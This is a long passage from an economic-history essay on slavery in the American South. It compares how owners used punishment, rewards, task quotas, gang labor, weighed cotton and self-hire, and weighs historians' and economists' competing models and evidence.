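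Because guns make refusal worse, each unit lets the employer cut the pay for success by one unit. He saves that unit only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a. A unit of guns is therefore worth 0.8 to an employer whose worker succeeds 80 percent of the time and 0.4 to one whose worker succeeds 40 percent of the time. If ηχ(g) is the total cost of the guns, he keeps adding them until

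ηχ′(g) = a

so that the last unit costs exactly what it saves. Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion.

Less obviously, the employer in this model uses less coercion on a worker who has better alternatives. Such a worker costs more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, pays for success less often and gains less from using coercion to cut that pay. The result depends on effort being hidden. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the employer could dictate the level of effort, the worker's outside option would no longer affect how much coercion the employer used.

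In the model, an employer with a more valuable product wants more effort, which pushes pay for success up, but he also uses more coercion, which pushes it down. If the first effect is stronger, the workers under the most coercion also get the highest pay. Cash payments to slaves in a plantation ledger therefore do not show that their owner was coercing them less.

Chwe's model also differs from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's on whether coercion can be efficient. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2010) note that coercion typically increases efficiency in Chwe's model. In their own model, coercion may raise output but always reduces the combined welfare of worker and employer, because the employer spends real resources on guns merely to shift welfare from the worker to himself.

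Acemoglu and Wolitzky also offer another explanation for Fenoaltea's pattern, which doesn't depend on fear or a poor signal. An owner has more reason to coerce a slave who becomes better at his present job, so the slave has a reason not to learn, and even to sabotage the equipment. A skill that he could use elsewhere has the opposite effect, because it improves his outside option. He would rather learn barbering, which could support him in any free city, than the quirks of one sugar mill. If careful work depends mainly on skills specific to one workplace, coercion will be poorly suited to it. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and carpentry is a counterexample, since it requires great care but the skill would be useful almost anywhere.

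### Relaxing the assumptions

Dari-Mattiacci's formulas in their simplest form assume that people are neutral about risk, so a reward of 5 is worth four times a reward of 1.25. Someone who dislikes risk would value the larger reward at less than four times the smaller one. Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) point out that large bonuses with a low probability can therefore be very costly, because the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. Heavy punishments probably also cost the owner more, since a second whipping may cripple a man who could have worked after the first.

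Xu Lee analyzes a version of the model in which each additional unit of reward or punishment costs the owner more than the one before. The owner then always uses some of each, because small rewards and light punishments cost him almost nothing. With k = 3 and a slave who cannot leave, punishment provides 75 percent of the total incentive at q = 0.9, half at q = 0.75 and a third at q = 0.6. There is no longer a sharp switch between reward and punishment, but punishment's share still rises as signals become more accurate. This version seems closer to how owners behaved, since many whipped slaves and also paid them for extra work.

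The assumption that a slave either works or doesn't is harder to repair. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sliding scale of effort is more realistic. It also allows for a case the simple model cannot show, in which owners can coerce at so little expense that they push people to work until the last bit of output is worth less than the suffering it causes. But effort also varies in kind. A slave hoeing cotton can move quickly or can spare the young plants. If his owner can observe his pace well but his care poorly, whipping him for slowness will produce finished rows with half the crop cut down. The owner might do better to threaten less, even though he can see the pace clearly. Fenoaltea's pattern would then appear even among slaves whom fear didn't make clumsy.

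Signals of effort can also have more than two levels. Xu Lee shows that when costs are proportional and better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort, the owner needs to punish only the worst outcome and reward only the best. The accuracy of the signal in ordinary cases then matters less than its accuracy at the extremes. A brickyard owner might learn very little about effort from the usual variation in the bricks but a lot from a kiln that someone let go cold overnight.

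All these schemes also require the owner to keep his word, and withholding a promised reward is as tempting as seizing the earnings of the carpenter on self-hire. The owner is also tempted to skip a threatened punishment, because carrying it out involves some loss to him and the slave no longer seems to deserve it. If the threat was large enough, the slave worked, so an owner who understood the model would know that the bad signal was a mistake. His only reason to whip a man he believed innocent would be to make the threat work next time.

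Concern for future work can be enough to make an owner keep his promises, as with the carpenter's fee. In Xu Lee's repeated version, a worker who sees the employer go back on a reward or a threat never makes an effort for him again. Less accurate signals require larger rewards, which the owner is more tempted to withhold. Suppose that he values the next round of work at 90 percent of the present one. At q = 0.6, the reward is 5 and its expected cost is 3, so he gains by keeping his promise only if the slave's effort is worth at least about 3.56 to him each time, a margin of 0.56 over the expected cost. At q = 0.75, the reward is only 2 and the required margin falls to 0.22.

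An owner with a doubtful reputation might have to promise a larger reward. Kvaloy and Olsen study an employer who honors the contract only with some probability, and find that a lower probability can lead to stronger incentives under quite standard assumptions. In the simple model, a slave at q = 0.6 who believed his owner kept his promises half the time would need a promise of 10 instead of 5.

Threats can also be too weak. In the simple model, a punishment below the minimum merely fails to produce effort, but *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?* (Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson 2015) suggests that it can be counterproductive. In the experiment, volunteers played a game in which one person can repay another's generosity, and the experimenters varied the strength of the punishment. Punishment could reduce cooperation, but this effect disappeared when the punishment was stronger. Players who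 stand to lose a little money are in a very different situation from slaves, but the result is a reason not to assume that any punishment will produce effort.

The most serious doubt is whether owners used violence mainly to get work done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe that in standard models an employer with perfect monitoring would never punish anyone, because the threat would be enough. But owners punished slaves a great deal. Fenoaltea counts 125 page references under "brutality" and "whipping" in the index of *Slave Testimony*, John Blassingame's collection of slaves' own accounts. Either the owners' signals of effort were often wrong or the violence had other purposes.

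Hanson's *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* draws on a collection of advice that southern planters wrote for one another in the mid-1800s. His impression from reading it was that most threats of pain had purposes other than making slaves work harder. Planters tended to ask for similar hours and effort from all slaves of the same age, sex and health. They also imposed many rules about when to get up, whom to marry, what to wear and which church to attend, and usually enforced them with beatings. Hanson suspects that the planters were displaying their dominance while telling themselves that they were helping.

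Planters' advice is a biased source, because men writing for their neighbors tend to describe the conduct they want credit for. Some of the rules also protected output, as Barzel's examples of forced washing and efforts to keep whiskey from slaves show. An owner could easily check whether a slave was in his cabin at nine o'clock, so Dari-Mattiacci's formula would favor threats for enforcing a curfew whatever the owner's motive. The formula does not explain why an owner who cared only about wealth would want to choose a slave's church. An owner who enjoyed domination would in effect have a lower k, and might whip slaves even when his signal was poor. Allowing for such owners makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because nobody recorded k.

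Overseers often did the whipping instead of owners. Hanson notes that few overseers had a direct stake in the farm's profits and that they changed jobs often, so an overseer lost little if he injured someone. Suppose that k was 3 for the owner and 1 for his overseer, and that q was 0.6 for both. At that signal quality, punishment costs less than reward only if k is below 1.5, so the owner would have offered a reward, while his overseer would have punished. Some owners gave their overseers full discretion and refused to hear complaints from slaves, but many others insisted on approving every punishment themselves.

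## The task system: fixed daily quotas and free time

Rice planters on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia assigned each slave a fixed daily task. A slave who left it unfinished risked a whipping, while one who finished by early afternoon could spend the rest of the day as he liked. Most other plantations used gang labor, which lasted all day however fast anyone worked. Morgan (1982), in *Work and Culture*, traces the task system to the early eighteenth century, when clergymen in South Carolina were already complaining that slaves grew enough to feed and clothe their own families. By the 1750s a day's task in the rice fields was a quarter of an acre.

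### A day in the rice fields

Olmsted, in *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856), describes a Georgia rice plantation he visited in 1853. The owner appears only as "Mr. X." in the Documenting the American South text, but Morgan identifies him as Richard Arnold. Embankments divided his rice land into fields of about twenty acres, and open ditches cut each field into quarter-acre rectangles. Before a gang started on a field, its driver, also a slave, staked out the tasks with a five-foot rod and showed each person his share. A full hand might have to hoe half an acre of rice, sow two acres, or thresh five to six hundred sheaves. Task size depended on the ground. A ditcher had to dig a thousand cubic feet a day in clean meadow but only two hundred in a dense cypress swamp.

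Arnold sorted his field hands into four classes. Children began as quarter-hands and rose through half-hands and three-quarter hands to full hands, and people moved down again as age or sickness weakened them. A three-quarter hand did three-quarters of the full task. During the visit, Arnold learned that Little Sam, a short but sturdy twenty-year-old, was still working with the three-quarter hands, and ordered the driver to move him up.

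Work began at sunrise. Olmsted saw one or two people leave the field soon after one o'clock and several more at about two. Between three and four he met a dozen women and several men walking home. He thought the tasks would not have been excessively hard for a northern laborer. Former slaves remembered similar hours. Morgan (1983), in *The Ownership of Property by Slaves in the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Low Country*, quotes Scipio King, a field hand who sometimes did two tasks in one day and had the next day to himself.

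Theodore Weld's antislavery book of 1839, excerpted in Sage American History's *First Hand Views of Slavery*, gives a harsher description. In it, only a few of the strongest slaves finish before sunset, others work until eight or nine at night, and anyone who fails to finish is flogged. Olmsted was the guest of a slaveholder and Weld was campaigning against slavery, so Olmsted's account is probably too mild and Weld's too harsh. But plantations also differed, and Olmsted himself heard a man boast that he made his slaves do double the customary tasks.

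### Why the strong and the weak had the same quota

Barzel argues, in effect, that planters gave people of unequal strength the same quota to avoid the ratchet effect. If quotas had been fitted to apparent strength, every slave would have tried to seem weak. Under a customary quota, working fast one day did not add to the next day's task, so slaves had no such reason to hide their strength.

Suppose that three full hands can hoe at most 8, 10 and 14 rows a day. An owner who knew these limits, as the owner of an emulation might from trials on copies, would demand exactly that much from each man and get 32 rows. Now suppose he knows only that no full hand can do fewer than 8, and he sets each man's quota by watching him work. The two stronger men pretend to be as weak as the third, and the owner gets 24 rows. If he instead demands 9 rows from everyone and never changes the number, the stronger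 men gain nothing by pretending. They hoe 9 rows each and stop, while the weakest man works to his limit and falls a row short, so the owner gets 26.

| | Weakest (8) | Middle (10) | Strongest (14) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 8 | 10 | 14 | 32 |
| Individual quotas, hidden ability | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Uniform quota of 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 |

If a full day is ten hours and starts at six, the middle man finishes at three and the strongest shortly before half past twelve. The owner gets 2 rows more than he did with individual quotas but gives up the 6 rows that the stronger men could have hoed in their free time.

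Raising the quota to 10 would bring in 28 rows, but it would also drive the weakest man two rows past his capacity instead of one, and the harm probably grows faster than the shortfall. Suppose the owner loses the equivalent of 1 row to injury, sickness and flight when a man's quota is one row too high, 4 when it is two rows too high, and 9 when it is three. A quota of 9 then leaves him with 25 rows, while quotas of 8 and 10 each leave him with 24.

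Arnold's quotas were uniform only within a class, and Barzel mentions the classes too. Such grading need not have brought back the ratchet effect if owners relied on traits that are hard to fake. Arnold moved Little Sam up because of his age and build, and Olmsted does not mention how fast Sam had been hoeing. Sickness is easier to fake and could get a slave lighter work, so some people on the rice coast probably had the same reason to hide their pills as the slaves in Barzel's examples.

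A uniform quota still reveals ability, however, because everyone can see the strongest man walking home at noon. Barzel recognizes that owners must not give extra work to people who finish early, but he does not say what stopped them. Some owners did it anyway. Harry Porter, a former field hand whom Morgan quotes, said that when slaves on his plantation finished even half an hour before sundown, their master gave them more to do the next day. They therefore had good reason never to finish early. Raising everyone's quota would not have helped the master, because the slower hands would then have wanted the fastest man to slow down too. The system therefore depended on the owner's promise not to add work as well as on his ignorance, since he could easily find out who was strong only as long as he did not act on what he learned.

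### The slave who could not finish

The weakest man in the example cannot finish his task however hard he tries. If the owner lets him off, the other two may claim to be weak as well. Barzel thinks this explains why an owner who cared only about wealth might still work a valuable slave to death, since seeing the weakest man collapse would teach the others that claiming weakness was no use. An owner would not have this reason to run a weak machine until it broke, because machines cannot pretend to be weak. Barzel finds a cruder version of this practice in African slave caravans, where captors usually killed people who fell behind, to discourage others from pretending that they could not go on.

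Barzel has little direct evidence that this happened on plantations. He quotes the historian Kenneth Stampp, who wrote that driving slaves hard enough to injure their health was typical of large plantations and rare on smaller ones. This fits the theory, since the owner of a hundred people knows less about each of them. But the pattern could also arise if large plantations had more overseers who lost nothing when a slave died. Barzel's theory also implies that owners would pay for slaves of similar strength, though he admits that his evidence for this is scanty. It includes Olmsted's remark that the laborers on large Mississippi plantations were mostly tall, sinewy young men.

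Several practices on Arnold's plantation protected the weak. He set lighter tasks for the lower classes of hands and expected drivers to give weaker hands the less weedy rows. A driver who had misjudged the difficulty of the ground could excuse people from finishing, but he could not add to a task once he had set it.

Slaves also protected each other. James Sparkman, a planter, wrote that faster hands customarily helped slower ones to finish and that nobody ever objected. Richard Mack, a former slave, said he helped others so they would not get whipped. In the example, the strongest man could hoe the missing row and still stop work soon after one o'clock. The owner would get 27 rows without injuring anyone, so planters had reason to allow it.

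### Watching the work or checking the ground

Barzel treats tasking as a choice about what to monitor. An owner who monitors effort needs someone watching all day. If he monitors results, someone can check them once, when the job is done, but must check quality as well as quantity, because people who can go home when they finish have a reason to be careless.

Olmsted saw both methods on the same plantation. Arnold ordinarily assigned the burning of stubble, done to kill weed seeds, by the task. Heavy rain had made the work harder in some places than in others, so equal plots no longer meant equal work, and he had some women do it by the day under a driver instead. They burned the ground well enough but covered no more than a quarter of the area he expected from task work, and he scolded them for laziness. Barzel takes the scene as a hint of how owners chose between the two methods, while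 Morgan uses the smaller area to explain why planters seldom had people work by the day. The comparison probably overstates the difference in output between the methods, because the rain also slowed the burning.

Drivers made people redo careless work, so rushing lost them more time than it saved. A planter writing in 1833 recommended a method that needed less inspection, which was to give each slave the same plot all season. A slave who left weeds at the first hoeing would have to clear them at the second, which made him the residual claimant to some of the benefit of his own care.

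The task system is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners stop offering rewards once they can measure output. A driver could measure a hoed quarter-acre almost exactly, but the person who had hoed it still got the afternoon off. Dari-Mattiacci's model assumes that every slave finds the work equally hard, so an accurate measure of output is also an accurate measure of effort. Rice planters, however, could measure a person's output without knowing how much more he was able to do.

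### What slaves did with the afternoon

Each family on Arnold's plantation had half an acre for a garden and could keep pigs and fowls. The Arnolds bought all their eggs and poultry from their own slaves. Arnold credited these purchases to the sellers' accounts, and he owed them about five hundred dollars when Olmsted visited. Other slaves sold their time. In 1773 the Methodist preacher Joseph Pilmore, stranded on the bank of the Santee River at three in the afternoon, hired some slaves who had finished their tasks to ferry him across.

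Slaves had an economic right to their own crops and livestock for decades before the law allowed for it. According to Morgan, South Carolina's legislature prohibited slaves in 1714 from growing corn, peas or rice for themselves, and denied that they could own hogs, cattle or horses. By 1751 it merely forbade them to sell rice and corn to anyone except their masters.

The best evidence of how much slaves owned comes from the Southern Claims Commission, which after the Civil War compensated loyal southerners for supplies that Union troops had taken. In Liberty County, Georgia, the commission paid 89 former slaves. Morgan calculates that their claims averaged $357.43 and ranged from $49 to $2,290. Almost all had lost hogs, and 53 claimed horses. More than half of the 89 had been field hands.

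The commission seldom doubted that these claimants had owned the property they listed, and white planters backed up many of the details, though people claiming compensation have a reason to exaggerate. It paid only about 40 percent of what they asked for, mostly because it refused items such as buggies and chickens that were not army supplies. A more serious limitation is that the claims leave out slaves who had owned nothing. Most former slaves who gave an estimate said that 15 to 20 percent of the people on a plantation owned horses, which is probably a better guide to how common substantial property was.

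None of these people had legal title to their property while they were slaves. Joseph Bacon, one of the claimants, admitted this, but said that "a master who would take property from his slaves would have a hard time". Fathers left animals and money to their children, and a widow could inherit cattle from a husband who had belonged to a different owner. Slaves also received their rations however much they grew. If owners had cut the rations of slaves with good crops, the slaves would have had less reason to grow more, which is an example of the ratchet effect.

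### Who decided how much was enough

Olmsted writes that custom had settled the size of most tasks, although a landowner measured his own fields and could in principle have made the plots as large as he liked. An owner who systematically raised the tasks risked a mass flight of slaves to the swamp. A South Carolina planter made a similar point in 1822, adding that such an owner would lose the respect of his neighbors. The task for splitting fence rails was a hundred a day in the 1750s and hardly changed for a century.

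Slaves could still argue over their customary tasks. In 1767 a group took a dispute with their driver to their owner in Charleston, saying that their tasks had been harder than other people's. He was sympathetic because he knew that tasks could differ greatly, and a man named Paul had told him that a slave called Jimmy had a bad one that day. The customary area could also grow when the work became easier. In the late eighteenth century planters moved rice to tidal swamps, where they could flood the fields with river water, which left slaves much less hoeing to do in summer. Plots of about half an acre then began to appear, so slaves did not keep all the time they saved, and they had more banks and ditches to dig in winter.

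### Why the rice coast?

The historian Mark Smith says that historians still disagree about the origins of the task system. Morgan emphasizes the crop most. Tobacco needed close attention at every stage, while rice was hardy and needed only a few fairly simple operations. The drainage ditches also happened to divide the land into units that made each person's work easy to measure. He finds a parallel in the British West Indies, where planters used tasks for coffee and pimento, whose berries they could weigh by the basket, and gangs for sugar cane, which was too bulky to weigh separately for each worker. This explanation is close to Barzel's theory because it depends on how easily work could be measured.

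The crop cannot fully explain the task system, because coastal planters later used tasks for cotton. One Georgia planter warned in 1796 that this was impossible, but growers on the sea islands succeeded. Most inland planters used gangs. James Henry Hammond tried to replace tasks with gang labor on his inland cotton plantation and apparently failed. Many of the slaves there had probably come from a rice plantation on the coast, and they seem to have brought the task system with them.

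Owners' absence is another possible cause of the task system. Lowcountry Africana's *Freedmen's Labor in Coastal South Carolina* quotes a planter's daughter, Elizabeth Allston Pringle, who wrote that for white people to stay on the family's rice plantation through the summer "would be suicide" because of fever. Such families were away for almost half of each year, and the historian U. B. Phillips argued that they needed a routine that could run without them. Morgan objects that West Indian sugar planters were often absent too, yet they used gangs. Absence was therefore not enough by itself, but it may still have mattered where results were easy to check, because an owner two days' journey away could find out whether a field had been hoed much more easily than whether people were working.

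Other historians, including Daniel Littlefield and Judith Carney, argue that rice growing in the region began with West African expertise and depended on it, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *African Passages, Lowcountry Adaptations*. In a talk reported in The University Record's *Carney offers historical taste of rice cultivation in America*, Carney said that Africans were a majority in the Carolinas and perhaps had the leverage to trade their knowledge for the task system. Morgan is doubtful. Of the slaves who reached South Carolina before 1740 and whose coast of origin he could identify, only 15 percent came from rice-growing areas, and he found no record of local planters valuing such knowledge. But a few experts could have taught everyone else, and planters had little reason to write down what they had learned from their slaves.

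Bargaining over the size of tasks, at least, is well documented. It explains better than Barzel does why owners kept their side of the arrangement even though they could see who finished early. But it does less to explain why the system took hold on this coast, since slaves everywhere resisted hard driving and most still worked in gangs. Owners seem to have been drawn to tasks at first because the work was easy to measure, and slaves' resistance then limited how far owners could raise the quotas.

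Freed people kept defending the system after the Civil War. They refused gang labor and often insisted on contracts by the task. When an official of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that dealt with former slaves, tried to get workers on one Georgia plantation to work by the day, some begged to go back to tasks. One man asked what use it was to be free if he had to work harder than he had as a slave.

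## Gang labor and weighed cotton: what owners did when output was easy to measure

Most inland cotton planters made their slaves work until dark, however much they had already done. They never offered the bargain that former slaves on the rice coast fought to keep, which let workers stop once they finished a set task. These planters could also measure output easily, because at harvest they weighed each person's cotton every night and recorded the weight. If owners made concessions only because they lacked information, concessions should have disappeared during the cotton harvest.

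### Keeping up with the lead hand

Before the harvest, cotton hands often worked in gangs. *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (Baptist 2016) describes the method through the memoir of Charles Ball, whom a slave trader marched from Maryland to South Carolina in 1805. On his first morning, Ball went out to hoe weeds with 170 other slaves, in groups of about a dozen, each under a captain. Ball's captain, a fast worker named Simon, had to hoe at top speed while the others kept level with him. Ball noticed that the overseer only had to keep Simon hard at work. Anyone who fell behind left a visible break in the line.

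On one Tennessee plantation the rows were 550 yards long, so a single overseer could watch scores of people. Olmstead and Rhode (2015), in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, retell a scene described by the traveler Frederick Law Olmsted. He saw nearly two hundred hands crossing a field in parallel lines while a driver with a whip threatened them. They did not pause even when he and others charged past on horseback. Gangs in the tobacco country of Virginia and Maryland were smaller, and people in them worked at more individual paces, often where no white person could see them.

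An overseer watching a gang can see who is slower than the leader, but not how fast each man could go. Suppose the three men from the rice field example, who can hoe at most 8, 10 and 14 rows a day, work in a gang led by the middle man. The overseer gets 10 rows from each of the stronger two and drives the weakest past his limit, much as he would with a uniform quota of 10. But the strongest man, who could have gone home early under the task system, spends the whole day in the field at an easy pace. If the strongest man leads instead, the overseer can get 14 rows from him only by driving the other two far past their limits.

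Some overseers used extreme violence to enforce the pace. Allen Sidney, a former slave in Mississippi, saw a man fall behind and fight back when the driver tried to whip him into catching up. The white overseer rode over and shot the man dead as he lay on the ground, and Sidney recalled that the others kept hoeing.

### Weighing the baskets

Picking began in late August and could last into December or beyond. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) reports that planters did not use gangs for picking, and suggests the reason may have been that pickers differed so much in skill and each person's output was so easy to measure. At nightfall the pickers carried their baskets to the gin house, where drivers hung each one on a balance and the overseer chalked the weight beside the picker's name. Ball brought in 38 pounds on his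 first day, when most of the other men had 50 or 60. He understood that 38 was now his minimum and that he would be whipped if he picked less the next day.

About twenty years later a Mississippi planter told a young man named Israel Campbell to pick at least 100 pounds a day and threatened him with a lash for every pound he was short. Campbell picked 90, left his basket at the scales and hid in a hut, where the planter found him. Other overseers accepted some excuses. In the 1830s J. W. Monett, a Mississippi doctor, wrote that an overseer called up those who had brought in less than their usual amount and whipped them unless they had a good reason.

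Many owners copied these weights into ledgers. From 1847 Thomas Affleck, a Mississippi nurseryman, sold printed account books with columns for each slave's daily picking, in versions for plantations of up to 40, 80 and 120 slaves. *Accounting for Slavery* (Rosenthal 2018) uses plantation records from the West Indies and the South to argue that planters practiced an early form of scientific management. They experimented on slaves, such as by moving them from crop to crop and planning their meals and lodging. The term "scientific management" comes from Frederick Taylor, who later timed factory workers' movements to find faster methods. Rosenthal told Harvard Business Review, in *Plantations Practiced Modern Management*, that it was still unclear whether Taylor's methods descended directly from the plantations.

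Olmstead and Rhode think this comparison goes too far. The printed books had no forms for whippings, picking contests or payments to slaves for crops from their own plots. Of 67 plantations whose records of individual picking covered more than one season, 30 had a gap of at least a year. These gaps are a good reason to doubt that planters studied long-run trends, but an overseer needed only a recent weight to decide whether to whip someone.

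The books also helped owners check on overseers. In 1834 Andrew Jackson, then president, wrote to his son that their cotton crop had come in far below what they had been led to expect. Jackson told him to keep a cotton book in future, recording each hand's daily picking, and to hold the overseer responsible for its accuracy.

### Four times as much cotton

Olmstead and Rhode collected such records from 142 plantations, covering 509 plantation seasons between 1801 and 1862, with about 704,800 daily entries for 6,200 slaves. For each plantation and season, they calculated the average weight a person picked in a day, then fitted a trend to the logarithms of these averages. For upland cotton, the kind grown inland, the trend rises from 28.1 pounds a day in 1801 to 114.2 in 1862, or about 2.3 percent a year. After they allowed for region, time of year and the size and sex of the workforce, the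 daily picking rate still more than tripled.

Some of the increase came from planters moving west to better land. In 1862 the estimated picking rate was 125 pounds in the newer states and 84 in the older ones. But when Olmstead and Rhode compared each plantation with itself in other years, the rate still rose by 1.87 percent a year, so better land cannot be the main explanation. The apparent advantage of larger crews vanished in the same comparison, so crew size does not explain the increase either.

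### Seeds or the whip

Baptist argued in his 2014 book *The Half Has Never Been Told*, and again in his 2016 chapter, that owners got this increase mainly through torture. They whipped people who missed their quotas and raised the quotas of those who met them. Pickers had to keep finding faster ways to work, such as learning to pick with both hands. Olmstead and Rhode give most of the credit to new varieties of cotton. In 1806 Walter Burling brought seed from Mexico City to Natchez, and over the following decades breeders crossed its descendants with local plants. The new cotton had large bolls that opened wide, so the fiber hung out and was easy to grasp.

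The best evidence that the seeds affected how much slaves picked comes from Lewis Stirling's Louisiana plantation, where they picked two kinds of cotton in 1847. They picked a variety called Mastodon on four of the season's 86 picking days. Olmstead and Rhode compared what each of 58 people picked on Mastodon days and on other days, allowing for the date, and found that they picked 32 percent more on the Mastodon days. Four days is a small sample, but the pickers and their owner were the same for both varieties.

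Another Louisiana plantation, Oakland, has records from before the Mexican varieties arrived and from after slavery ended. In the 1810s its slaves averaged 74 pounds a day in October. On two October days in 1866, twenty freed men and women averaged 157 pounds. Two days might not be typical, and Olmstead and Rhode note that picking fell on other plantations just after the war. Still, the freed workers picked more than twice as much as slaves had on the same plantation half a century earlier.

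The two sides have argued most about Sea Island cotton, a long-fibered kind grown on the coast. Picking rates for it hardly changed in the 35 plantation seasons that Olmstead and Rhode found. Planters there had whips too, so the two economists concluded that better management or harsher treatment was unlikely to explain much of the rise in picking rates inland. Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, correctly replied that coastal planters used the task system, under which quotas hardly moved, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the seeds from that of the labor system. In Murray's *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015), Olmstead added that output per slave had not risen much in rice or tobacco either. Rice was also grown under the task system, so it has the same problem. Tobacco is a better comparison because its growers used gangs,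 but Olmstead gives no figures for it.

Baptist also points out that British officials took American seed, gins and even planters to India and still could not compete with the South. Their failure fits his view that they lacked slavery, but it also fits Olmstead and Rhode's view that they lacked varieties bred for Indian conditions. Even in Mississippi, the Mexican seed had needed years of selection before it did well.

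Baptist's evidence for the quotas and whippings comes from about fifty former slaves, roughly twenty in nineteenth-century narratives and thirty in interviews from the 1930s. They had little reason to invent this part of their stories, since white abolitionist editors generally believed that slave labor was inefficient, and the interviewers' lists of questions mostly left out how cotton was weighed. Olmstead accepts that some former slaves described rising quotas and beatings, but denies that their accounts show that new methods of torture caused the growth in output. Ball's overseer already had a scale, a slate and a whip in 1805. Owners who used much the same tools in 1860 got several times as much cotton, which suggests something else had changed.

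The economists Olmstead and Rhode, in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling historical evidence more generally. One of Olmstead's specific complaints, in Murray's roundtable, is that Baptist's name for the method, the "pushing system", does not appear in writing about American slavery from the period. Another is that a person's picking could vary by 30 percent or more from one day to the next, so owners would have had to lower quotas as often as they raised them. The second objection seems weaker. If a woman picked between 110 and 160 pounds a day, depending on the weather, her owner could hold her to a minimum of 100 all season and raise it to 110 the next year.

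The seeds probably account for most of the increase, and Baptist himself grants that they were part of the cause. But the dispute matters less for the study of concessions than for the history of cotton. Suppose a picker needs twelve hours to pick 40 pounds, and a new variety lets her pick twice as fast. If custom fixes her task at 40 pounds, she can now stop after six hours. If her owner raises her quota to 80, she works as long as before. According to Baptist, inland owners raised quotas whenever the seeds improved. By weighing the cotton, they could see how much easier the work had become and keep the gain.

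### What the scales could not weigh

Even when the scale was accurate, the weight of cotton picked was a flawed measure of effort, because rain or a thin field could lower the amount each person picked. An overseer could compare pickers on the same day to tell bad weather from one person's idling, but not from an agreement among all of them to slow down. Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, several times had all his field hands whipped because the total was too low. They may have been holding back, as he believed, or the weather may have reduced the total.

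A quota set in pounds also gave people a reason to add weight that was not cotton. Baptist reports that pickers hid rocks, dirt and melons in their baskets, and George Womble, a former slave, remembered people sprinkling white sand on cotton still wet with dew. Hurried pickers also pulled off leaves and stems, which lowered the quality of the fiber. Overseers therefore had to inspect the baskets as well as weigh them, and they whipped people for both light and "trashy" picking. A basket did not always hold one person's work, because some people stole cotton from their neighbors' baskets and some owners let small children add theirs to their parents'.

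An owner could not tell from the weight of someone's cotton whether that person was about to run away, and the punishments that followed the weighing gave people a reason to do so. Olmstead and Rhode found that several slaves on one Mississippi plantation fled to avoid punishment for light or trashy picking. An owner who whipped everyone below the quota might collect more cotton that week but lose a person worth many bales.

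### Races for an old hat

The scales recorded how much people picked, which could be less than they were able to pick. Thomas Stevens, a Georgia slaveholder, had an inexpensive way to find out how much the people he owned could do. John Brown, one of them, recalled that Stevens would choose two or more of his strongest hands and have them race across a marked piece of ground, hoeing or picking, for a prize such as an old hat. Stevens timed them with his watch and used the winner's speed to calculate a day's work for everyone.

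A prize like this fits Barzel's theory well, because Stevens was paying for information about ability that the ratchet effect otherwise gave his slaves good reason to hide. But once they understood how he used the result, they would have competed only if they wanted the hat very badly. Fogel and Engerman described daily and weekly races, with prizes for the winning team and the best picker. After years of archival research, Olmstead and Rhode concluded that such contests were rare and that slaves probably dreaded them. Planters made people pick on Sundays far more often than they offered prizes.

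Pay for Sunday work is harder to explain by poor measurement. Solomon Northup, who spent twelve years as a slave in Louisiana, wrote that custom there let slaves keep what they earned on Sundays. An owner could weigh Sunday's cotton as easily as Monday's, so he did not need to pay for it to learn who was working. More likely, custom had already given slaves the day off, a small but real concession that easy measurement did not end, so anyone who wanted their labor on Sunday had to pay for it.

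### Why pickers had no free afternoons

Rice planters also measured output well, but they could not tell from a finished task how much more a person could do. A cotton picker had to keep working until dark, so the weight of cotton she picked was closer to the most she could pick, at least on days when she was afraid to hold back. This may partly explain why only the rice planters commonly let people leave early.

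Free time was also expensive for owners at harvest. In the early nineteenth century a slave could plant and tend about twice as many acres of cotton as he could pick, according to Olmstead and Rhode, so an afternoon off in October could leave saleable cotton in the field. This would have given owners a reason to refuse free time whether or not they weighed what each slave picked.

The people picking inland cotton often had little power to bargain. Owners and traders moved about a million slaves to the new cotton states between the 1780s and the Civil War, separating many from their families and from neighbors who knew what a customary day's work was. Baptist argues that owners used violence to make these migrants give up the limits on work they had known in the East. On the old rice coast, a planter who increased the tasks faced a community that had defended their customary size for generations.

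Sea Island cotton suggests that this mattered at least as much as measurement. Its planters also kept daily picking records, and if Baptist is right that they used tasks, they let people stop early even though they had the figures. Planters did not always honor the limits. In October 1858 John Edwin Fripp, a South Carolina planter, noted that he had whipped nearly all his pickers for covering no more than a task a day, when he thought they should cover more ground or bring in more cotton.

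James Henry Hammond, the planter who apparently failed to impose gang labor on slaves used to working by task, also had detailed information, and few planters can have known more about their harvest. His records from the 1840s give the number of people at each job, the cotton picked from each field every day and the total output of each field, but not what each person picked.

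## Self-hire: paying an owner a fee and keeping the rest

A cotton planter could weigh what a slave picked in a day, but an owner whose slave caulked ships had nothing to weigh. A caulker hammered oakum, a loose rope fiber, into the seams of a hull to keep the water out. He might work at one shipyard on Monday, at another on Thursday, and at neither if it rained, so his owner would have had to follow him around the harbor to measure his effort. Moes (1960), in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, writes that owners hired such artisans, whom nobody could supervise at their trade, "to themselves".

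Under self-hire, the owner gave up control of the slave's hours, choice of employer and spending in return for a fixed fee. The slave became the residual claimant, meaning he kept whatever he earned above the fee and bore any shortfall. The owner only had to count the payment, and no longer needed to know how many days the slave had worked, how hard he had worked or what wage he had agreed to.

The owner could count the money, but he could not tell from it what the slave was planning. A man who could travel to look for work could also travel toward a free state, and his savings could pay for the trip. He might also fail to pay the fee, and suing him was pointless because anything he had already belonged to the owner. Since he kept what he earned above the fee, he also had a reason to overwork. A slave who worked nights to save faster suffered the strain himself, but if his health failed early,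 much of the loss fell on his owner.

### Three dollars every Saturday

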